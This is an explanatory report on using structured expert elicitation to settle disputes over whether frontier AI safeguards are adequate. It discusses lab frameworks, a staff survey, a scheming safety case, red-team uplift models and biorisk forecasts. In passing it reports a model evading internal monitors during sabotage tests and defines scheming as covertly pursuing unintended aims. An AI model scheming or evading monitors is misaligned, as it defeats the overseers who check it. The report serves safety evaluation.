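# Structured expert judgment for resolving disagreement over AI safeguard adequacy

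## What reviewers of AI safeguards disagree about

Structured expert judgment is a family of procedures for getting usable numbers from experts when a decision cannot wait for the data that would settle it. A facilitator, who gives no estimates, asks every expert on a panel the same precisely worded questions. The experts, or reviewers, answer with numbers and state how unsure they are. Practitioners call this documented questioning elicitation. The facilitator tests how good the experts' numbers tend to be, where possible, and combines the answers by a rule that the organisers chose before anyone answered. Volcano observatories and nuclear regulators have worked this way for decades. AI companies now face similar decisions. Once a company has trained a powerful model and built protections around it, it must either release the model or hold it back, and informed people often disagree about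 which to do.

The methods go back to the 1950s, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by splitting the accident into smaller failures and giving each a probability. Some of those probabilities had to come from engineers' judgment, which left open whose judgment to trust. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed testing experts on questions with known answers and weighting them by their scores.

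### Safeguards and the people who judge them

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from causing or enabling serious harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, ban accounts, and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most capable models, distinguishes harm by a malicious user who exploits the model from harm by a misaligned model, one that acts on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI might address the risk of misuse by arguing that the model still refuses when users try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), that monitors would catch malicious users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might address misalignment by pointing to the model's values, oversight of its actions, or limits on what it can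 access.

Safeguards are adequate if they reduce risk enough, by a stated standard, to permit release. OpenAI's standard is that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify what probability of such harm would be low enough. A critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the safeguard standard "super vague" and could not tell what level of assurance would meet it.

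Much therefore depends on who applies the phrase. OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads the report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It may seek outside expert opinion but does not have to. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group's guidance then goes to company leadership for the final decision. A board committee provides oversight.

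OpenAI has since applied the standard to a model in its highest risk class. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A competent reader could rely on either of these public findings to judge the safeguards.

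The arrangements are also changing. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

European rules add a process but not much precision. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary tool, developed by 13 independent experts, that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Measure 3.3 of the Code commits signatories to model each systemic risk, meaning roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice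 for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). They must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on the risk scenarios they have already written, and take into account the information they have gathered. Other measures require them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, set acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". The Code includes expert panels as one optional way of gathering information.

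Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that the Code doesn't define which methods count as state of the art and that the field has reached no consensus. They also list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to better risk models. A company could therefore use a structured panel under the Code, but little in Measure 3.3 would stop it from holding an informal meeting instead.

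### Four kinds of disagreement

Two reviewers who reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards may disagree about what words mean, the value of some quantity, which threats the analysis must cover, or how much risk is tolerable. These disagreements need different remedies, but people in a meeting rarely identify which kind they have.

Reviewers may mean different things by "severe harm". OpenAI's definition starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) defined it for their own work as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The two dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. Reviewers who used different definitions without saying so could agree on every fact about a model and still give very different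 probabilities of severe harm.

Reviewers can agree on what their terms mean and still disagree about a quantity. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from a fixed set of tests, and reviewers may disagree about what share of attempts would succeed for a skilled attacker who has weeks to adapt. One may expect little change from the test result, while another may expect the refusals to fail almost completely. The question has an answer in principle, but nobody knows it when the decision is made.

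Reviewers can also disagree about what a safeguard assessment should cover. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had left cyber risks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 report. He understood the argument that cyberattacks might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice. Coverage can also be incomplete for a threat that everyone agrees to include. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Even an excellent estimate of how often the classifiers catch dangerous requests would not have applied to those conversations.

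Finally, reviewers can agree on the risk and disagree on whether to accept it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Reviewers may disagree about whether a rival's conduct makes a small extra risk tolerable or has no bearing on what OpenAI may impose on the public, and more facts about the model would not resolve that disagreement.

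Elicitation can directly address disagreement over quantities. It helps indirectly with disagreement over words, because nobody can give a sensible probability for an event without knowing what counts as the event, so a careful facilitator has to settle the wording first. It can help a little with coverage. A facilitator can ask each reviewer to list threats before seeing anyone else's list, and can ask how likely harm is to come from outside the combined list. But a panel that answers only the questions it is given will not notice a missing one. Reviewers can also say how much risk they would accept, but the average of their answers would have no particular authority. That choice belongs to whoever answers for the release. A structured process can at most make them state it before the elicitation, as a release rule that says which combined result permits release.

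### Probabilities, percentiles and pools

Reviewers give subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Someone who assigns 0.1 to an event should regard it as fair to stake 1 euro on a bet that returns 10 euros if the event happens. The number doesn't have to come from repeated trials, so it can be used for a one-off event such as the release of a new model. Two reviewers can also hold different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

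For a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, facilitators usually ask reviewers for percentiles. Suppose the question is how many hours a hired team of attackers will need to find a jailbreak that works on nearly every request. A reviewer who gives 10 hours as the 5th percentile, 60 as the 50th and 400 as the 95th thinks there is a 5% chance that the team needs less than 10 hours, an even chance that it needs less than 60, and a 5% chance that it needs more than 400.

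Calibration, which Cooke also calls statistical accuracy, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events she gives a 20% probability happen, and about nine in ten of her ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contain the true value. A single case can barely test calibration. If a reviewer gives a disaster a 2% probability and it happens, she may have been badly wrong or merely unlucky. This is a serious difficulty for AI safeguards, because the events that matter most are rare and may never occur. Cooke addresses it by scoring reviewers on seed questions, which are questions from their field whose answers the facilitator knows, or will soon know, but the reviewers do not.

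A reviewer can easily be well calibrated by being vague. A range from one hour to ten years would almost always contain the answer but would help nobody. Informativeness measures how concentrated a reviewer's distribution is compared with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range. A good reviewer is both calibrated and informative, but calibration should come first because a narrow range that misses the answer does more damage than a wide one that contains it.

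There remains the step from many opinions to one. A panel can combine by discussion, talking until it agrees on a figure. Discussion lets a reviewer who knows something pass it on, and it also lets rank and confidence do the work of evidence. Or the facilitator can combine by formula, leaving each reviewer's answer as it stands. The usual formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of the reviewers' probability distributions. For a single event it reads

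P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ is the first reviewer's probability, w₁ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. Say that three reviewers give 2%, 4% and 30% for some failure (again, invented figures). With equal weights the pool is 12%. If scores on seed questions had earned them performance weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it would be 5.6%. Under a release rule with its limit at 10%, the choice of weights would decide whether the model went out. And neither average reveals why the third reviewer said 30%. He may be a poor judge of probabilities, or he may have thought of an attack that the others missed, and finding out takes a conversation. Delphi and several later methods therefore mix an exchange of reasons with a formula.

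### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is one of the better-documented examples of present practice. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields, and reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Most of the company's automated tests of autonomy were no longer informative because its models had reached the top of the scale, so the determination rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

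METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the sixteen participants at first chose an answer higher than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it had counted one of the five as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

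METR objected most strongly to the answer scale. Sixteen people who all tick "under 50%" may each believe 1% or each believe 45%, and a finding of very low risk depends on the difference. METR also doubted that staff were calibrated on such questions, because its randomized trials on AI and programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It rated other faults as minor. The survey's title named the risk level at stake, and its main table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, wording that might nudge people toward low answers. There were only sixteen responses, and the follow-up went only to people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even a gentle follow-up of this kind corrects errors in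 only one direction, because an employee who had misread the question and answered too low would not have been contacted.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) states that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, METR's readiness to publish so much criticism is more informative than its agreement.

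The respondents judged what the model could do, not whether any safeguard would stop it. The faults would matter just as much in a survey about safeguards, because they lie in the wording, the answer scale and the handling of dissent. METR proposed neutral wording, a larger sample, a description of how much each respondent had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or freedom to give any percentage. These remedies are ordinary elicitation practice and would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

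### A safety case with unclear boundaries

The second example, a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a problem that better numbers would not have solved. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI. DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

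Barrett and colleagues had six people spend about a day a week for three months on the published case, with little input from DeepMind. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but they could not establish what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm. It was unclear whether "the model" meant only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The team could not tell whether the case included a human misusing a scheming model, or whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini.

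The team then disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both happened without any concealment, through access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks. The Knight Capital example is weaker than the team suggests, because the loss falls short of the team's own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they provide little evidence about how often oversight would catch deliberate sabotage, but the CrowdStrike case alone is enough to put the premise in doubt.

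If DeepMind had instead asked a panel for the probability that Gemini has the stealth of a top human, the pooled answer might have been a fraction of one percent. Even if the reviewers were extremely well calibrated, that figure would not have settled whether harm requires such stealth, which systems the claim covers, or what counts as severe. Two members of Barrett's team tried a formal method for weighing how strongly the evidence supported the claims. They found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The review's recommendations start with steps to take before anyone weighs the evidence: the developer should state which decision the case supports, define the harm, describe the system and where it will run, and give the period for which the argument holds.

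## Turning "adequate" into questions with checkable answers

Reviewers asked "are the safeguards adequate?" must each decide which harms count, over what period, from which users, and how much harm is too much. No later event will show who was right. A facilitator therefore replaces the question with quantities that someone could later measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the need for a metric of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that metric for a given level of risk.

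### The clairvoyant's test

Decision analysts check the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact, past and future, but has no judgment. The question is clear if she could answer it without asking what anyone meant. Ronald Howard set out this clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988).

The clairvoyant could not answer "Will the safeguards hold?" without asking against whom, for how long, and what counts as holding. "Will anyone find a jailbreak within 60 days of release?" is better, but she would still need to know whether a prompt that works on a single request counts. She could answer "Will any member of this test team, within 60 days of release, obtain answers to at least eight of these ten requests that the named graders mark as complete?" Because she has no judgment, she could read every transcript and still not know which answers gave "meaningful"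 help, so a word like that needs a marking scheme.

Loose wording has caused problems for real panels. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports an elicitation on the health risks of two flame retardants. The experts warned that differing interpretations of the questions might have influenced the answers. They also had different ideas of what a policy action was, and they wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence".

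A clear question can still be a bad one if reviewers have no relevant experience. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) recommends asking experts for quantities they might observe directly. A professional safeguard tester has seen how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak, but she has never seen the yearly risk of a catastrophe change. The decision depends on that risk, so someone has to work out how the hours relate to it.

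### From red-teaming hours to expected damage

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make that connection. The developer's assistant can give real help with some large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low and can't argue that the model is too weak to matter. The threat is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer first expresses a verbal risk level as a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year, and then defends the claim that the assistant will not raise risk above that number.

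Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a malicious user would need to make. A red team paid for defeating the safeguards tries to get answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent. To avoid interrupting the work, testers continue even when their accounts would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how hard it is to get around a ban. The result is E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

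An uplift model turns this curve into risk. Its other inputs come from experts:

- a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the damage if one succeeds
- f(t), the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend on an attempt
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t with no assistant, and p_pre(t), the chance with an unprotected one
- Q, the number of requests a person makes per day with the unprotected assistant

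The safeguards enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A user of the protected assistant reaches the same chance of success as a user of the unprotected one, but later, by the time it takes to evade the safeguards. The risk in each situation is then R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, which is the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success. Uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with none. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none, apparently a slip.)

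Suppose, with invented figures, that a user makes 5 requests a day and that evading the safeguards adds 30 days to the time he needs for 100 requests. He gets his 100 answers by day 20 without safeguards and by day 50 with them. If the unprotected assistant gives him a 2% chance of success by day 20 and 6% by day 50, then his chance with the safeguards is 2% at day 50, because he has received only 100 answers by then. Suppose also that his chance with no assistant is 1%, that ten people a year each try for exactly 50 days, and that each success causes $1 billion of damage. Expected yearly damage is then $100 million with no assistant, $600 million with an unprotected one and $200 million with a protected one. The safeguards cut the uplift, which is the expected yearly damage the assistant adds, from $500 million to $100 million.

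Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind it and accept that some are false, but think developers can make all of them err on the side of caution. That looks difficult for the assumption that the number of attempts is the same whether or not the assistant exists. If safeguards brought each person's chance of success back to 1%, the calculated uplift would be zero even if the assistant had led a thousand more people to try. Raising *a* would not help, because the difference it multiplies would still be zero.

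The safety case also relies on the developer to keep the red team working after release and to fulfil its promise to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example inputs, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month was soon enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

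Reviewers can usefully forecast E(r), because a red team can measure it before release and again afterwards. The other inputs are defined clearly enough for the clairvoyant to give their values, but people may never learn them. Successful attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate the chance of success from them. Jackson and colleagues point out that the baseline, what attackers achieve without AI, also gets harder to observe once AI is part of everyone's work. The model therefore splits one vague question into several clear ones, but people can check only some of them.

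### Carrying probabilities up an argument

Some parts of the same safety case are claims rather than quantities. For instance, the developer must argue that the test requests represent what a novice would ask for, and that the testers are better than novices at evading safeguards. The only evidence for many of these claims is "expert assessment". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for assigning probabilities to the lowest-level claims and using them to calculate confidence in the conclusion.

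Assessors first check that the conclusion follows from the claims below it, then look for anything that could defeat the argument, and only then state their confidence as subjective probabilities. At the bottom of the argument, they separate what was measured from what it means. For example, "The testers found no working jailbreak in 500 hours" is a measurement, and an expert has to judge how probable it makes the useful claim "Novices will not find one." Each step may also rest on a side condition, such as that the testers faced the same safeguards as the public will. If assessors assign 0.8 to a lower claim, 0.9 to the side condition and 0.95 to the inference itself, their confidence in the claim above is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

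When several claims support one conclusion, the right formula depends on how they support it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which assessors have confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three claims.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 0.55 |
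| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before, which makes it likelier | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| All remove the same doubts, with complete overlap | the largest of the three | 0.90 |
| They remove doubts independently of one another | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

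Dependence accounts for only part of the spread from 0.55 to 0.997. If all three claims must be true, the result stays between 0.55 and 0.80 however the claims depend on each other. The rest of the spread comes from whether the conclusion needs every claim or only one of them. People arguing about a safeguard can easily confuse these two structures. A monitoring process fails if the monitor misses the attack, nobody reads the alert, or nobody closes the account. But if refusal training, a filter and a human check all cover the same request, the safeguard fails only when all three do.

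Dependence between layers like these greatly affects the chance of failure. In the last two rows of the table, the same three judgments imply a 10% chance of failure with complete overlap and 0.3% with independence, a difference of more than thirtyfold.

Bloomfield and Rushby also rework an example from earlier research on AI safety cases, in which the conclusion is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Confidence is 48% that monitoring detects the attack within a day, 81% that staff then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% that they take the system offline within a day after that. Bloomfield and Rushby's older, most cautious formula adds up the doubts and gives an overall confidence of 0. Multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%, which Bloomfield and Rushby argue is exactly right here. Each later claim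 is worded to assume that the earlier step succeeded, which removes the problem of dependence between the claims.

The method handles doubts about independence less well. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the two checks are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% sure of that independence, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. This discount is too harsh, because the 95% from testing would remain even if the two checks overlapped completely. Giving independence a 90% weight and complete overlap a 10% weight yields about 99%.

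Critics of such methods fear that numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the danger and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about the seals. But they also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They use numbers to supplement a logical review, not replace it. A panel also faces the problem that many top claims, such as "the software is correct", will never have a recorded outcome, so nobody can later check whether 0.76 was a good probability.

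### Risk with and without the safeguard

A panel can also skip the detailed model and ask reviewers to estimate the risk directly, once with the safeguard and once without. The difference between a reviewer's two answers is their estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

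The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%. The institute then asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. When they also supposed that certain protections were in place, it fell to 0.4%. By these estimates, the protections would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

That result is weaker evidence for AI safeguards than it looks, because it reflects several protections together. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and defend against jailbreaks, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% doesn't show how much the companies' safeguards contributed. Subtracting one median from another is also risky, since the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. To find out what a safeguard achieves,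 a facilitator should vary only that safeguard and calculate the difference for each reviewer before combining the results.

The institute also asked the experts how the risk would change if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Their median estimate rose to 1.5%. Most participants expected no AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Because the institute had asked about the risk given the capability separately from the date, the mistake about the date did not invalidate the risk estimate, and 1.5% became the more relevant figure. But that figure came from the same people who misjudged AI progress by five years or more, and events in 2028 are unlikely to show whether it was accurate.

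Paired questions are easier to check when one experiment can answer both. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In effect, the trial measured part of the gap between p_none and p_pre. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

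So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners at a laboratory bench. In a 2026 study by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, non-experts with AI outperformed those with only the internet on nearly all of the computer-based biology tasks. The choice of what to forecast therefore matters, because a panel forecasting test scores and a panel forecasting bench work could both be well calibrated and still give a decision-maker opposite impressions of the danger.

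The trial result only slightly changed forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI multiplied novices' success rate by five, forecasters raised their median only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that someone with laboratory skill would still face many obstacles to causing an epidemic. Reviewers may therefore predict the measurable quantity perfectly and still disagree about how much it affects the risk of harm.

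### How finely to divide a question

Splitting a question lets each reviewer answer the part she knows and shows where reviewers disagree. Two reviewers whose estimates of the yearly risk differ tenfold may disagree only about the number of attackers. But each new part requires another guess, and the guesses then have to be combined. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are because their results depend on poorly grounded assumptions.

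The number of possible links between parameters also grows faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters make ten pairs, and ten make forty-five. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that the parameters are independent, though this is rarely justified. Cyber risk models that use elicited estimates for many steps of an attack are exposed to this problem, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

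Suppose an attack needs five steps and reviewers give each a 50% chance of success (invented figures again). Multiplying these chances, which assumes the steps are independent, gives about 3%. But if all five steps succeed or fail together, depending on whether the model is skilled enough, the true figure is 50%. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If the attacker has five alternative routes, each with a 50% chance, and needs only one, the assumption gives 97%, while complete dependence gives 50%. Because the error can go in either direction, a facilitator can't correct for it with a standard margin and has to ask how the steps or routes are connected.

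Safeguards are especially likely to share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques that always fail together protect no better than one. Experiments suggest that even programs written separately can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs' failures coincided. If a company builds a filter from the same model the filter is meant to guard, the two could share blind spots, though not necessarily all of them.

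The best remedy is often to ask reviewers either how likely the filter is to miss a request that the model has already failed to refuse, or how often a request gets past both. Testers can count the second directly, without anyone working out how the two failures are related. It makes sense to stop dividing a question when reviewers would know less about the parts than about the whole.

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, add a useful rule for sources of uncertainty that assessors cannot quantify. Assessors must report each one next to the result and state that the result is conditional on their assumption about it. Benford and colleagues wrote for the European Food Safety Authority, whose panels must give regulators a usable answer from incomplete science.

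### An invented release decision

A hypothetical company has built a powerful model and must decide whether to release it. Its staff disagree about the safeguards, so it convenes a panel. The facilitator asks about a single quantity, S, which is the percentage of scripted misuse attempts that get substantial prohibited help in a fixed exercise run by independent testers in the 60 days after release. Under the company's release rule, it may release the model only if the panel's combined probability that S exceeds 20 is at most 0.20.

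The 20% is a share of attempts, and the 0.20 is a limit on the panel's probability that the share exceeds 20%. This means the 80th percentile of the combined distribution must be no higher than 20%. A panel could think 10% the most likely result and still block the release if it saw a one-in-four chance of a result above 20%. The company, not the panel, sets the 0.20 limit.

S passes the clarity test only if the scripts exist before the elicitation starts, along with a marking scheme that defines "substantial" and specifies which help is prohibited. The rules of the exercise must be specified just as carefully, because they can change the result considerably. Clymer and colleagues compare several ways to run a red-teaming task. Testers might lose credit for every wrong submission, submit as often as they like within a rate limit, or know in advance what information they are trying to extract.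 Each version is easier for the testers than the one before. The facilitator also has to record which service the testers will use, since Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its feedback platforms, and whether a fix that the company makes on day 30 counts for later attempts.

Using one combined percentage avoids much of the trouble with dependence. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all the safeguards running, so the result already includes any tendency of refusals and filters to fail together. But S is a very indirect measure of severe harm. It does not measure how many people would try, how much damage they could do, or what a skilled attacker could achieve with prompts that are not in the scripts. The company needs a separate argument that an S of 20 or less keeps those risks tolerable, and reviewers who reject that argument should be able to say so in writing beside their numbers.

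If the company holds the model back, the 60 days never begin and nobody observes S, so reviewers must answer assuming the release goes ahead. Over many decisions, a panel that is too optimistic will see its mistakes in the test results, but one that is too pessimistic may never discover them unless the company pays to run the same test on an unreleased model.

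## Choosing the panel and the seed questions

Once the target question is clear, a facilitator needs people who can answer it and seed questions to test how far their answers can be trusted. Colson (2016), in *How to conduct a classical model study*, lists the seed questions before recruitment, though most organisers would recruit first. Her order is practical because the facilitator needs specialists to help find good seed questions, and a specialist who has helped cannot then serve as a reviewer. If the facilitator fills the panel first, there may be no specialists left to help.

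Choosing the panel and the seed questions takes longer than a release schedule allows. A researcher wrote for METR (2026) that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. A company that wants a panel therefore has to prepare it before the model is ready.

### Recruiting reviewers

The World Health Organization enrolled 72 experts to estimate how much of the world's diarrhoea and other infectious disease comes from food (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*). The organisers asked contacts in food-safety networks to nominate experts, and continued taking referrals until they could fill panels of typically 8 to 12. They selected for education, years of experience and geographical coverage. They did not select on publications alone, because that would have excluded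 public-health field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, a similar American study, ignored publication records when deciding who was eligible, and kept experts off panels for pathogens they knew little about.

A weakness of peer nomination is that people nominate colleagues they know and respect. AI safety is a small field, and a chain of referrals that starts inside one company could produce a panel that shares that company's assumptions. Starting several chains in unconnected groups reduces this problem. For a question about safeguards, the facilitator might start with professional testers, engineers who build filters for other companies, investigators who see real misuse, and forecasters with good records on unrelated subjects.

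Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend choosing experts who vary in knowledge, age, experience and gender, as a rough guide to variety in how they think. They report that 5 to 12 experts are enough for a fairly stable equal-weight average. In a smaller group, one unusual answer can change the average a lot, and each person beyond twelve adds very little. The usual advice is 4 to 10 reviewers, plus a few extra in case some drop out. No formula gives the best mix, and Hanea and colleagues admit that it often depends on resources.

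Reviewers should also declare their interests. The WHO asked every nominee for a declaration, evaluated the declarations itself, and barred the chairs and members of the task forces that ran the study from its panels. An AI company could likewise bar the staff who wrote the safeguards report from the panel but let them present evidence to it. Other interests are harder to deal with. A reviewer may own shares in the company, work for a rival, hope for a contract, or have campaigned in public against the release. If the facilitator excluded everyone with a stake, few people who know the safeguards well would remain.

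Seed questions do not solve this problem. Nobody gains by slanting an answer about last year's test results, so a reviewer can score very well on the seed questions and still slant the answer that the release decision depends on. The facilitator can at least calculate the combined result with and without the reviewers who declared an interest, and report both. Hanea and colleagues add that the facilitator and the analyst should also be neutral about the outcome, which is difficult if they work for the company.

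### Reputation as a substitute for measured accuracy

Seed questions take a lot of work to write, and weighting reviewers by reputation would avoid that work. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After short introductions, the participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and answered again.

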